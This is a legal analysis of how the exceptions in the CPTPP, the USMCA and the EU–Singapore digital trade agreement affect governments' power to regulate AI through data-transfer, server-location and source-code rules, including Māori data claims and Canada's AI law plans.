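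Article 29.1 also applies the general exceptions to the data articles. Mitchell and Samlidis see nothing in the CPTPP to suggest that the general and specific exceptions exclude each other, so a government with a data rule can invoke both. A government that demands source code to check for discrimination must fit its aim within the GATS list. Its most promising ground is public morals, which WTO adjudicators have applied to aims as varied as animal welfare and social inclusion. It would then have to pass the full necessity test and could not rely on the milder word "required".

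### Māori claims about the e-commerce chapter

No trade panel has tested these exceptions, but New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal has examined whether they protect Māori interests well enough. Parliament set up the Tribunal in 1975 as a permanent commission of inquiry to hear claims that the Crown (the government) has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs.

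Papaarangi Reid and other Māori claimants brought a case about the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the CPTPP's predecessor. In October 2020, they and the Crown signed a mediation agreement on parts of the dispute, but the two sides still disagreed about the e-commerce chapter.

Much of that disagreement concerned Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about themselves. Mitchell and Samlidis explain that for Māori, this continues an older claim to authority over *taonga*, or treasured possessions, which include language, stories and traditional knowledge. Much of that knowledge now exists as digital files. Some definitions of Indigenous data cover only information that derives from Indigenous peoples, such as health records or descriptions of customs, while others include any information that "may affect" them.

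The claimants argued that the chapter would make it harder for New Zealand to keep Māori data in the country or control what foreign companies did with it. They also worried that the source-code article would hinder checks on whether algorithms treated Māori unfairly. They considered exceptions poor protection because the government would have to risk a trade dispute to find out whether they worked, and that risk might discourage it from acting.

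The Crown replied that the agreement left enough freedom to regulate. Each side had an expert on trade law. Jane Kelsey, a law professor at the University of Auckland, supported the claimants' concerns, and Mitchell gave evidence for the Crown.

In a later article, Mitchell and Samlidis describe several protections besides the public policy exception, including the exclusion for information that others hold or process "on behalf of" a government. They reject the broadest reading, under which a government could escape the chapter by ordering private companies to store data. They would ask whether the government would ordinarily have access to the information, whether the storage serves a public purpose, and whether a private company would ordinarily hold such information itself. If the Crown, Māori and a cloud company jointly built a facility for traditional knowledge or health data, the exclusion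 would probably apply, even though the company ran the servers.

New Zealand also has an exception in Article 29.6. It allows measures that New Zealand "deems necessary to accord more favourable treatment to Māori", including to fulfil its obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi. New Zealand may not use these measures for arbitrary or unjustified discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. A panel can review whether New Zealand has met those conditions, but the panel cannot interpret the Treaty of Waitangi. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga's *Informal Aide de Memoire on the Treaty of Waitangi Exception* (2025) includes New Zealand's 2001 agreement with Singapore in the history of such clauses.

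The words "deems necessary" give New Zealand more discretion than the data exception does. But the clause covers only "more favourable treatment", and a rule requiring every company to protect Māori data does not obviously favour anyone. New Zealand could answer that the rule gives Māori a protection other people lack. If that argument fails, it has fewer other defences, because it did not reserve a general right in its CPTPP schedules to adopt measures for Indigenous peoples. Chile reserved the right to adopt "any measure according rights or preferences to Indigenous peoples", and Peru has a similar reservation.

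### What the Tribunal found

The Tribunal ruled for the claimants in *The Report on the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (Waitangi Tribunal, 2021). It found that the e-commerce chapter created significant risks for Māori and that the Crown had fallen short of its duty of active protection by relying on exceptions and exclusions to deal with them. The Tribunal made no recommendations, preferring to leave the next steps to good-faith negotiation between the Crown and Māori through existing processes.

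Mitchell and Samlidis object that the Tribunal gave too much weight to political and normative considerations and too little to the freedom that the CPTPP's text preserves. Their reading of the text is largely persuasive for the data rules, though less so for the source code rule, which has no public policy exception. But the Tribunal had to decide whether the Crown had protected Māori interests with enough care when it accepted the chapter, whereas a trade panel decides whether a particular measure is lawful. Even a defence that would probably succeed before a panel leaves Māori with some risk.

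Suppose New Zealand forbids companies from sending recordings of Māori elders abroad to train speech software unless the elders' *iwi*, or tribe, agrees. Japan complains on behalf of a developer. New Zealand would almost certainly have a legitimate objective, since the CPTPP's preamble mentions cultural identity and traditional knowledge. The rule also treats New Zealand and Japanese companies the same way.

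Japan proposes contracts that would let the recordings leave New Zealand but forbid developers to use them for anything else. New Zealand could answer that officials would struggle to detect a breach overseas, and that it is difficult to remove what a trained model has learned from a recording. With evidence on both points, New Zealand would probably win. If the law instead covered all information that "may affect" Māori, including traffic counts and rainfall records, Japan could show that a much narrower rule would protect the elders just as well.

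New Zealand's chances in that case would not depend on the Tribunal's report. A CPTPP panel has no duty to follow a national inquiry, and most of the Tribunal's recommendations do not bind even the New Zealand government. Japan might quote the report to show that New Zealand's own Tribunal doubted the exceptions, but those doubts would carry little weight against the treaty's wording. The report could also help New Zealand by documenting why Māori data needs protection.

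### Revising the text

The mediation agreement tasked Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, a Māori body formed to influence trade policy, with identifying options for a different Treaty of Waitangi exception. That work was still under way in January 2025, when the body set out the existing clause's history and the Tribunal's findings on it. A new clause could state that New Zealand may protect Māori data even through measures that do not amount to "more favourable treatment".

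New Zealand could use such wording in future agreements, but amending the CPTPP requires the other parties' agreement. In 2023 the parties agreed terms of reference for a general review of the pact, which gave them an occasion to reconsider the e-commerce chapter. The most useful change for giving AI regulators more certainty would be a public policy exception in the source-code article, because the data articles already have one.

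## The USMCA exceptions and Canada's plans for AI rules

Canada belongs to both the CPTPP and the USMCA, so Japan could challenge a Canadian AI law under the first and the United States under the second. A defence that works against Japan may fail against the United States. When the USMCA's negotiators adapted the CPTPP's rules, they tightened the exception for data transfers and left out the one for server location. They also extended the source-code rule to algorithms, but expressly allowed regulators to obtain code in some circumstances.

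### Data transfers and the competition footnote

Article 19.11 of the USMCA, in the text published by Global Affairs Canada, forbids a government to "prohibit or restrict" cross-border transfers of information that a company makes for its business. The CPTPP first recognizes national regulatory requirements, which the USMCA article does not, and then says that each party "shall allow" these transfers. In Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation*, a witness from the American think tank called the USMCA wording an improvement because it implies that cross-border data flows are the norm. The change of verb probably matters less than the changes to the exception.

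Paragraph 2 contains the exception for legitimate public policy objectives. Its conditions resemble the CPTPP's, but it uses "necessary" where the CPTPP uses "required". Some scholars think "required" gives governments more latitude, which Canada could not claim under the USMCA. In a neighbouring article on privacy, the USMCA parties also recognise the importance of keeping restrictions on flows of personal information "necessary and proportionate to the risks presented".

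Under a footnote, the exception does not cover a measure that treats data transfers differently solely because they cross a border, if this puts another party's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. The agreement between the United States and Japan has a similar condition, but the CPTPP does not.

Suppose Canada bans companies that transcribe medical appointments with AI from sending the recordings abroad. A Canadian company with servers in Montreal could continue as before, while an American competitor would have to rent or build servers in Canada. The ban treats transfers differently only because they cross the border, and it harms the American company, so the footnote would probably disqualify the ban. Canada might reply that the border matters because its officials cannot enforce patient confidentiality abroad. That argument has some merit, but it would justify almost any ban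 on transfers abroad and leave the footnote with little effect.

Canada would have a better case if it allowed recordings to go anywhere that enforces an adequate standard of confidentiality, and held storage inside Canada to the same standard. The rule would then depend on how well a place protects patients' confidentiality. Canada would still have to prove that the restriction was necessary.

### Server location

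Article 19.12, which bans local-server requirements, has no exception for legitimate public policy objectives, unlike its CPTPP equivalent. A panel would be unlikely to infer one, because the negotiators wrote such an exception into the article just before it.

The omission also weakens the exception for data transfers. A ban on sending recordings abroad in practice forces companies to use servers in Canada, so the United States could also bring a claim under Article 19.12, where Canada could not use the public policy exception. Canada would argue that its law regulates where recordings go and does not mention servers, and that the American reading would make the exception in Article 19.11 nearly useless. Even if that argument succeeded, it would not protect a law that explicitly requires servers in Canada. Canada could rely only on the general exceptions, even for a rule that companies keep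 one copy of their records in the country.

The agreement's financial services chapter bans local-server requirements only so long as financial regulators have immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to the data they need. The digital trade chapter has no matching condition for AI regulators. If Canada defended a local-server rule as necessary for supervision, the United States could propose guaranteed remote access as a less restrictive alternative and point out that the three governments already accept it for banks.

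Quebec has cheap hydroelectric power that data-centre operators want, and it could supply them on condition that they follow its rules on data. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, warned in the magazine Policy Options in May 2026 that a trading partner could challenge such a condition as a disguised server-location requirement. The strength of that challenge would depend on the condition. If Quebec made data centres encrypt patient records, it would not be requiring anyone to put a server there. The challenge would be stronger if Quebec made them keep Quebecers' data in the province, though Quebec could answer that a company that buys none of its electricity could still serve Quebec customers from elsewhere.

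### Source code, algorithms and the allowance for investigations

The source-code rule in Article 19.16 is broader than the CPTPP's. It is not limited to mass-market software, so it protects a program written for one bank as well as a chatbot that anyone can download. It has no exclusion for critical infrastructure. It also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code", whereas the CPTPP mentions only the code.

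Those last words limit the protection of algorithms. If Canada required an employer's software supplier to explain in general terms which qualifications its program favours, the supplier would not be disclosing a defined sequence of steps. But the United States could argue that Canada was in effect demanding the algorithm itself if it required the supplier to disclose every step and weighting. The article also does not stop a regulator from ordering a company to correct a fault found in outside testing.

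Paragraph 2 allows regulators and courts to obtain code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" or legal proceeding. They may also order a company to preserve the code, which is useful because a developer may replace a program several times before an inquiry ends. Under a footnote, handing over the code does not harm its trade secret status.

This allowance is more useful to a regulator than an exception with a necessity test. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program misses a series of tumours and Health Canada orders the American supplier to produce the code. Canada would only have to show that the order fits the paragraph, without proving that no milder measure would have worked.

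The paragraph, however, provides for the company to give the code "to the regulatory body", which leaves it unclear whether a government may send the code to a private auditor instead. The word "specific" is also open to argument. It plainly covers an inquiry into one product after an accident, and probably a spot check on a named company. It is much less certain that it covers an audit every developer must undergo on a fixed schedule, which the later section on audits discusses.

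### What Article 32.1 adds

The general exceptions are in Chapter 32. Article 32.1.2, in the International Trade Administration's *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023), incorporates paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) of GATS Article XIV for several chapters, including "Chapter 19 (Digital Trade)". These paragraphs apply *mutatis mutandis*, with the changes needed to fit the new setting. Because Article 32.1.2 covers all of Chapter 19, a government can invoke these grounds against a claim under Article 19.11, 19.12 or 19.16.

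The list of exceptions for digital trade is shorter than the one for goods. Article 32.1.1 incorporates all of GATT Article XX for the chapters on goods, food safety and technical standards, but not for Chapter 19, on digital trade. The services list applies to claims under Chapter 19 whether digital products are goods or services, a question the parties left open in a footnote. The longer goods list would apply to a claim that Canada's technical standards keep out AI-equipped robots.

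Canada and the United States could also disagree about whether the GATS footnote on public order applies to digital trade. For the chapter on state-owned enterprises, the parties incorporated GATS Article XIV "including its footnotes", but for digital trade they mentioned only the three paragraphs. Canada could therefore argue that it need not show the "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" that the footnote requires. The United States would reply that the footnote defines a term in paragraph (a) and is incorporated with it. The American reading seems better, because nothing suggests that the parties wanted a looser idea of public order for software than for state-owned companies.

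Two other exceptions in the chapter could matter to a Canadian AI law:

- Article 32.5 allows a measure that a government "deems necessary to fulfill its legal obligations to indigenous peoples", provided that it is not a means of arbitrary or unjustified discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. For Canada these obligations include rights under section 35 of its constitution and self-government agreements. If such an agreement gave a First Nation control over its members' health records, Canada could use this clause to keep the records out of foreign training data. The clause would not cover a policy that Canada had merely chosen to adopt.
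- Article 32.6 takes Canadian measures on cultural industries, such as film, music and publishing, almost entirely outside the agreement. A duty to label AI-generated songs on streaming services might qualify. But the United States may respond to a measure that would otherwise have broken the agreement with one of "equivalent commercial effect", and it does not have to win a case first.

The agreement also has a broad security exception, which the section on frontier safety mandates takes up.

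### Is there an exception for routine oversight?

The Policy Options article describes Article 19.16's allowance for investigations as a narrow exception for specific enforcement proceedings and says that there is "no general exception for routine regulatory oversight". It argues that labour regulators therefore cannot meaningfully audit the software that sets wages and schedules for millions of Canadian workers. It compares this to a treaty that would stop Health Canada from inspecting drug factories.

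The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* similarly argues that the treaty article makes it harder for governments to deal with company algorithms that may be discriminatory, harmful or intrusive, and that this matters most to gig workers.

The claim is nearly right about the text of Article 19.16, which contains no exception specifically for routine oversight. But Article 32.1 applies to Article 19.16, so a government can defend a routine audit on grounds of public morals, public order or health, or as a means of enforcing another law. Rahimian Bajgiran describes Article 32.1 as the "only escape valve" for rules on server location, but does not apply it to source code.

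Paragraph 2 also allows more than the article claims. The article says that regulators can see code only after harm has occurred and someone has complained, but the paragraph requires neither. "Inspection" and "examination" ordinarily include checks on companies that nobody suspects, such as an official's visit to a restaurant kitchen. The comparison with drug factories also fails, because the paragraph expressly permits inspection.

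Even so, Article 32.1 is a poor basis for everyday regulation. Once Canada had admitted breaching the source-code rule, or a panel had found that it had, Canada would have to prove that its audits were necessary and fairly applied. Governments have rarely proved this under the WTO exceptions, and Mexico failed to do so in the corn dispute, the USMCA precedent on the general exceptions. A labour ministry would want a better chance of winning before funding an audit programme. The article's practical concern is therefore sounder than its account of the law.

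Rahimian Bajgiran asks for two changes to the treaty text on this point. The first would confirm that the existing exceptions cover non-discriminatory measures necessary to govern high-risk AI. This would settle little if it kept the word "necessary", because the United States could still dispute whether a particular audit was necessary. The second would exempt scheduled audits by labour and consumer regulators from Article 19.16, but only for defined types of system. This would be far more useful, because an exempt audit would not breach the article.

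The agreement already contains a model for a stronger clarification. In Annex 19-A, the parties agree that measures necessary to protect against online sex trafficking, child sexual exploitation and prostitution are necessary to protect public morals. They cite a 2018 American statute and provisions of a Mexican law as examples. Canada could ask for the same treatment of a named AI law, so that a panel would have no reason to reassess whether the law is necessary. The parties could do this by amending the agreement or through the Free Trade Commission, a body of ministers from the three countries that can issue interpretations binding on panels. Either route would need American consent.

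### The case that the present text is flexible enough

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, takes the opposite view. In comments to the US Trade Representative, CCIA (2025) called the USMCA's commitments "remarkably durable and sufficiently flexible" to accommodate changes in markets and domestic law. It urged negotiators not to change the digital trade chapter and said no credible evidence had emerged that the rules would constrain reasonable legal changes in the United States.

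That last claim concerns American law and does not show that a Canadian audit programme would survive a challenge. CCIA does not analyse Article 19.16 or the general exceptions, and its members benefit when foreign governments are unsure whether they may demand code. But its general point has some support, since Canada can already test systems from the outside, demand records, punish harmful results and obtain code for a specific inquiry.

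Global Affairs Canada's *Exceptions and general provisions chapter summary* describes the exceptions as generally meant to preserve the right to act in the public interest, including on health, the environment and national security. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada Gazette, Part I, Volume 154, Number 34* (2020) sets out Canada's interpretation of each article of the agreement. These documents show how Canada understands its obligations, but they do not bind the United States, and a panel would still have to apply the words "necessary to" despite a general assurance about the public interest.

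### What CCIA wants on AI and model weights

Although it opposes changes to the existing text, CCIA proposed adding an annex on AI. The three governments would set up a forum to align their policies and would accept a list of commitments. They would have to:

- let companies sell AI applications without having to disclose model weights;
- avoid favouring open or closed models in policy recommendations;
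- base mandatory requirements on risk, without arbitrary thresholds of users or computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers;
- distinguish between the companies that develop AI systems and those that deploy them;
- rely on industry-developed consensus standards where these exist;
- recognise the results of each other's conformity assessments, which are checks that a product meets a standard.

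It also wanted copyright exceptions that let developers train models without liability, the sharing of test results where no standard exists yet, and confirmation that the agreement's core rules apply to AI.

Policy Options reported that this annex would prohibit requiring disclosure of the inner workings of AI systems, and would rule out regulation like the EU's technical documentation duties or pre-release model testing. The filing is narrower than that. It names model weights, and a developer can document its training data or submit a model for testing without handing over the weights. The proposal on conformity assessment even assumes that governments will sometimes require tests.

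The request on weights suggests some doubt about the current law. If Article 19.16 clearly protected them, the industry would have less need for a new promise, although it might still want one to avoid litigation. ICPA, which tracks the review for importers, notes that the chapter does not expressly address weights or training data. A government could therefore argue that inspecting weights today breaches no duty. Under the annex it would lose that argument, and the proposal, as drafted, has no counterpart to Article 19.16's allowance for investigations.

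Whether the general exceptions would apply to the AI annex would depend on where the negotiators put it, because Article 32.1 covers only the chapters it lists. CCIA proposed attaching its undersea cable rules to the telecommunications chapter, which is on the list, but it did not attach the AI annex to any chapter. If the annex stood alone, Canada would need express wording to bring in the exceptions. Without that wording, Canada could have a new duty on model weights and no health or public-morals defence to a breach.

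### Canada's plans

Canada has been deciding what kind of AI law it wants. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. AI Minister Evan Solomon has confirmed that the bill will not return in its previous form, according to Policy Options. Ontario's privacy and human rights commissions issued six principles for responsible AI in January 2026, but these are not law.

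The lapsed bill shows that a Canadian law could stay fairly close to the treaty's allowance. As introduced in 2022, it would have let the minister order an audit on reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken its duties under the act. Such an order would have been easy to describe as a specific investigation, because it would have concerned a particular company and a suspected breach. The main difficulty would have been that the bill used independent auditors, while the treaty refers to giving code to the regulator.

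The government's more recent ideas depend less on source code. From 23 July to 23 September 2026, it consulted the public on AI transparency. According to ICPA, the consultation covered detecting and labelling AI-generated content, tracking serious incidents, and tracking what AI agents do and how they interact. The government promised a report on the responses "in the coming months" but had given no date as of 18 October.

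Canada could pursue all of these aims without breaching the three articles discussed here. A company can label a video or report an accident without revealing its code. But details that officials add later could cause a breach. If every incident report had to include the relevant source code, Canada would have to rely on the allowance or on Article 32.1. If companies had to store their agents' activity logs in Canada, it could rely only on Article 32.1. A rule that let companies keep the logs anywhere, but required them to produce the logs within a day of a request, would avoid the problem and might serve investigators just as well.

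### The joint review

The agreement's text may change before Canada passes any such law. The USMCA expires on 1 July 2036 unless all three countries extend it, and it required a first joint review on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico supported renewal, but the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", as US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer put it (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). The agreement stays in force, and the parties must now review it every year until they agree to extend it or it expires. Any of them may also withdraw on six months' notice.

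The digital trade chapter therefore still applies in full. As of 18 October, ICPA had found no legally effective change to it and no published American proposal on source code or model weights. American officials are taking comments for the 2027 review until 12 January.

Relations between Canada and the United States have been much worse than this procedure suggests. Canada broke off trade talks in August 2026, and the two countries then imposed new tariffs on each other's goods. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reported Prime Minister Mark Carney as saying that Washington had tried to limit Canada's freedom to make other trade deals, threatened protections for its language and culture, and insisted on steep vehicle tariffs. Greer disputed parts of Carney's account.

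Contacts have since resumed. At the start of November, Carney said the Americans were asking for less and offering more (Karadeglija, 2026, *More intense U.S. trade negotiations have started, Carney says*). By 2 December, Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal around the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, though their chief negotiator cautioned that a deal was not guaranteed (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). The talks reportedly centre on steel, aluminium and cars. If a separate deal did include promises about AI, Canada would need to write exceptions into it, because those in Article 32.1 would not carry over automatically.

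The tariffs also show that a good legal defence may do little to protect Canada. In June 2025, Canada announced that it would rescind its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American technology companies, and it completed the repeal in March 2026. No panel had ruled against the tax, but Washington had made it an obstacle to a wider trade deal. Washington could do the same with an AI law, even one that Article 32.1 would excuse.

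## The EU's exceptions and the digital trade agreement with Singapore

If the EU demanded the source code of a Singaporean company's AI system, it would have a clearer defence than Canada would have against the United States. The EU writes more of its protection into the trade obligations, so its regulators depend less on the general exceptions. Its digital trade agreement with Singapore contains a clause on the right to regulate, a separate safeguard for personal data, a list of exceptions inside the source-code rule, and general exceptions modelled on the WTO's.

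The European Parliament approved the agreement on 13 November 2025, after rejecting a motion to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether it was compatible with EU law, according to EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*. EDRi (European Digital Rights) is a network of campaign groups that opposed the deal. The agreement entered into force at the start of February 2026, according to The Online Citizen's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement establishing rules for cross-border digital trade* (2026). Its dispute procedure, taken from the EU-Singapore free trade agreement in force since 2019, covers every article, so Singapore could challenge an EU rule on AI before a panel.

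The protective clauses, in the text from the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026), differ in legal effect:

| Clause | Effect | What the respondent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, right to regulate | Guides interpretation | Nothing, because it is not a defence |
| Article 5(4), public policy | Excuses a breach of the duty on data transfers | A legitimate aim, no unjustified discrimination, and no more restriction of transfers than necessary |
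| Article 6(11), personal data | Takes priority over every duty in the agreement | A measure under its data protection law, which must offer general ways to send data abroad |
| Article 11(3), source code | Limits the source-code rule | Depends on who wants the code and why |
| Article 29, general exceptions | Excuses a breach of any duty | A listed aim, in most cases necessity, and compliance with the chapeau |

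### The right to regulate

In Article 3 of the EU–Singapore agreement, the parties "reaffirm their right to regulate" in pursuit of legitimate policy objectives such as public health, safety, consumer protection and privacy. This confirms a right they already have and gives them no new permission. The article also lacks the phrase "nothing in this Agreement shall prevent", which introduces exceptions elsewhere in the text.

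Ruiz Diaz (2025), in *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement*, quotes legal experts who call such clauses "superfluous" because WTO law does not treat the right to regulate as a free-standing exception. Martin Schirdewan, a co-chair of the Left group in the European Parliament, commissioned the study. The experts are right that such a clause adds no defence, but it can still help a respondent because a panel must interpret the rest of the treaty in light of it.

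The agreement's source-code article lets regulators obtain code to enforce laws with "legitimate public policy objectives", but the footnotes illustrating that phrase do not mention personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority, wanted negotiators to add it, according to its *Opinion 4/2025* (2025), but the published text does not include it. The EU could still argue that the list is open-ended and that Article 3 expressly treats privacy and data protection as legitimate objectives, and a panel would very probably agree.

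### Data transfers and trustworthy AI

Article 5 bans only five kinds of restriction on data transfers. A government may not require companies to process data on local facilities or keep it in the country, and it may not make transfers conditional on either. It also may not forbid companies to store or process data in the other party's territory, or to bring data into its own. The CPTPP and the USMCA, by contrast, cover restrictions of any kind. If the EU required AI developers to encrypt their training data before sending it to Singapore, it would probably not need an exception under Article 5's narrower list.

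Article 5(4) contains a legitimate public policy exception for measures on the list. It uses the word "necessary", as the USMCA does, but lacks the USMCA's footnote about harm to foreign competitors. It also covers local-server requirements, for which the USMCA has no such exception.

A footnote to the paragraph gives examples of legitimate aims, including "social cohesion, online safety, cybersecurity, safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and also covers "other comparable objectives of public interest". It requires interpreters to take account of how digital technologies change. Singapore would therefore struggle to argue that AI safety was an improper aim. But a panel must interpret what counts as a legitimate aim "in an objective manner", so the EU cannot decide this for itself, unlike a government under RCEP.

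In *Digital Trade Agreements*, a background paper for EDRi, Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) objects that this wording gives fundamental rights no priority over trade. That is true, but the same wording also stops Singapore from inventing a policy aim as a pretext for keeping European companies out.

The paper also warns that Article 5 could obstruct plans for a "sovereign cloud", which would keep sensitive data from sectors such as health, finance and defence on infrastructure under EU control. The risk depends on whose data a sovereign-cloud rule covers. The agreement has the usual exclusion for government information, so it mostly would not apply to a rule for defence ministries and public hospitals. The EU would have to justify a rule for private clinics under Article 5(4) and explain why a Singaporean provider could not protect the records equally well with strong encryption and keys held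 in Europe.

The article on data flows in the EU's Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the United Kingdom has no public policy exception. If the British government challenged the same rule for private clinics on behalf of British companies, the EU would have to rely on the personal-data safeguard or the general exceptions.

### What changed in the Japan agreement in 2024

The EU's 2019 trade agreement with Japan originally contained no duty to allow data transfers. The two sides promised only to reassess within three years whether they needed one. A protocol that took effect on 1 July 2024 replaced that promise with a ban on particular restrictions and a new article on personal data.

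The new text differs from Singapore's in two ways that could affect a case. Ruiz Diaz reproduces the clauses side by side, and the Japanese list includes a sixth forbidden restriction, which is requiring government approval before a transfer. Suppose the EU made carmakers get a permit before exporting the road-sensor data they use to train driving software. Unless an exception applied, the permit rule would breach the EU's duty to Japan, but it would not obviously breach its duty to Singapore.

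The other difference, which favours regulators, is that in the agreement with Japan each side recognises the other's right "to determine the appropriate level of the protection of personal data and privacy". Japan could hardly argue that the EU had simply chosen too high a level. The Singapore agreement has no equivalent sentence.

### The safeguard for personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies send personal data abroad only under certain conditions, for example if the Commission has decided that the destination country protects data adequately or if the recipient signs approved contract terms. Singapore has no adequacy decision, so its companies depend on the other routes.

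In 2018 the Commission drew up model clauses to keep these rules out of trade disputes. They let each party adopt the safeguards "it deems appropriate" and add that nothing in the agreement shall affect the protection those safeguards provide. According to the EDPS, the added sentence was meant to spare the EU from justifying its privacy laws under the strict tests of GATS Article XIV.

The agreement with Singapore omits that sentence. Under Article 6(11), nothing in the agreement prevents a party from taking measures under its data protection law that "it deems appropriate", including rules on transfers, as long as its law provides "instruments enabling transfers under conditions of general application". This is still a strong defence, because the EU would not have to prove necessity or satisfy a non-discrimination clause. A panel could review whether the EU had met the condition about transfer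 instruments, but it would have little scope to question what the EU considered appropriate.

The EDPS worries about that condition. EU law now allows member states to require that electronic health records used for patient care stay in the Union. It is unclear whether every order requiring particular companies to store particular data in Europe would count as a condition "of general application". But the opinion also suggests that the problem would be solved if Article 6(11) were read as satisfied whenever the EU has a general framework for transfers, such as the GDPR's, even if it restricts some transfers more tightly.

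That is the better reading of the words, since the condition concerns what a party's law provides, not the features of each measure. But if the EU closed every legal route for sending data to Singapore, Singapore could reply that instruments nobody can use do not "enable" transfers. The EU would then probably rely on Article 5(4). The text of that paragraph does not exclude data protection aims, although the EDPS assumes that the paragraph covers only other aims.

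Domínguez de Olazábal points out that the safeguard begins "Nothing in this Agreement", so it does not cover the older free trade agreement, whose commitments on services may imply a right to move the data those services need. The digital agreement confirms that services delivered electronically remain subject to those commitments. Singapore could therefore bring its complaint under the older treaty, and the EU would have to rely on that treaty's general exceptions. If Singapore complained at the WTO, the EU would likewise have to rely on the general exceptions in WTO law.

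### Authorisation for online services

Article 8 forbids governments from requiring prior authorisation "solely on the ground that a service is provided online". A footnote confirms that they may require it on other policy grounds. If the EU required licences for medical-advice AI systems because these can endanger patients, it would not breach this article, even if companies offered most of those systems online.

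### Regulators' access to source code

Article 11, the agreement's source-code rule, covers all software, not just mass-market products. Unlike the USMCA, it does not mention algorithms. The agreement does not define source code.

Ruiz Diaz argues that the ban also protects training data and model parameters, because a modern AI system consists largely of these. He relies on frameworks for open-source AI, which describe what a developer should release so that others can rebuild a system. Those frameworks do not address what "source code" ordinarily means in a treaty, and a panel would probably read the term more narrowly.

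Article 11(3)(a) preserves the right of regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies to require code for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. They may do so only to secure compliance with laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives, and they must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure.

This wording settles several points that the USMCA's allowance for investigations leaves unclear. The inspection does not have to be "specific", and it can take place before or after the software goes on sale. A private body can carry it out if the government has delegated the necessary powers to it. A later section considers whether the paragraph covers compulsory audits under the EU's AI Act.

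The paragraph uses the words "to secure compliance" without "necessary", unlike the similar ground in GATS Article XIV. Singapore might argue that the paragraph still implies some need for the code, and a panel would probably expect a real connection between the code and the law in question. But the EU should not have to prove that no milder measure would have worked.

BEUC (2025), the European consumer organisation, warns in a joint statement with EDRi and the European Trade Union Confederation that authorities may struggle to check whether a Singaporean AI system used for credit scoring, hiring or insurance claims discriminates against people. Suppose a French regulator suspects that such a system rejects older job applicants and orders the developer to hand over the code. The regulator is enforcing a law against discrimination, which is a legitimate objective on any sensible reading of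 the footnote. As long as the regulator keeps the code confidential, its order would very probably fall within Article 11(3)(a).

The result would be less certain if the developer were British or Japanese. The UK agreement lets regulators obtain code under laws on the "public safety" of users online, a phrase that fits a law on discrimination in hiring poorly. The source-code article in the Japan agreement, which the 2024 protocol did not replace, allows for competition remedies, intellectual property and procurement, but not for regulators' inspections generally. Under both agreements, the EU would probably have to rely on the general exceptions. The warning from consumer groups and unions therefore applies more to those older agreements than to the one with Singapore.

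The critics have a stronger case on two other points:

- **Access for competitors.** Article 11(3)(b) allows competition authorities and courts to remedy violations of competition law. It also allows laws that open up digital markets, but only through "proportionate and targeted" access to code that is "necessary" to address barriers to entry. Ruiz Diaz and Domínguez de Olazábal fear that large platforms will use these words to resist the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the biggest technology companies. They could do so if the EU ordered a platform to share code with its rivals. If Commission officials wanted to inspect the code themselves, the EU could rely on Article 11(3)(a), which contains none of these words.
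- **Access for independent groups.** Trade unions, researchers and campaign groups are not among the bodies in Article 11(3)(a), unless a government delegates powers to them. If the EU required companies to show their code to workers' representatives as a condition of selling scheduling software, it would need another exception.

Article 6(11) applies to the whole agreement, so the EU could also use it to justify a data protection authority's order for source code under the GDPR. The lack of a reference to personal data in the footnote is therefore less serious than the EDPS suggests.

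### Is the necessity test too hard to pass?

The agreement also has exceptions that apply to all of it. Article 28 protects prudential measures, such as rules to keep banks stable, and Article 30 covers security. Article 29 brings in the general exceptions from the 2019 free trade agreement, which Ruiz Diaz describes as following both GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV. The EU might therefore be able to rely on the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, a ground that the CPTPP and the USMCA do not offer for digital trade. This ground has an easier "related to" test, and the EU could perhaps use it to defend limits on the water that AI data centres use.

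Ruiz Diaz calls the general exception "almost impossible to apply", and Domínguez de Olazábal describes the necessity test as a high and often insurmountable threshold. Both cite the finding that only two of 48 attempts at the WTO succeeded.

That figure comes from Rangel's count, which includes failures at every stage, not just on necessity. Nearly two in five of the defences that had to prove necessity did so, which is a poor record but shows that the test can be passed.

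The criticism also overstates how often the EU would face the test under this agreement. EDRi claims that the source-code exceptions "remain subordinated to trade proportionality tests", but neither Article 11(3)(a), the most important of these exceptions for regulators, nor the safeguard for personal data has such a test. Article 5(4) does have one, although it requires only that the measure not restrict transfers more than necessary. A rule that kept non-personal data in Europe would have to pass this test, and the critics' doubts are reasonable in that case.

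The full test under Article 29 would matter mainly for measures that the specific clauses do not cover, such as compulsory disclosure of code to unions. The EU has good reason to be cautious about those measures, given the WTO record.

### The Commission's answer

The Commission's proposal for signing the agreement, quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)22*, presents it as a way to "ensure trusted data flows and address unjustified barriers to digital trade". According to the EDPS's summary, the proposal's explanatory memorandum says the data provisions are consistent with EU practice based on the 2018 model clauses and recognise each party's right to determine its own level of data protection. According to a summary of the Commission's position by Regfollower, a regulatory news site, the negotiators also preserved "regulatory space in pursuing legitimate public policy objectives".

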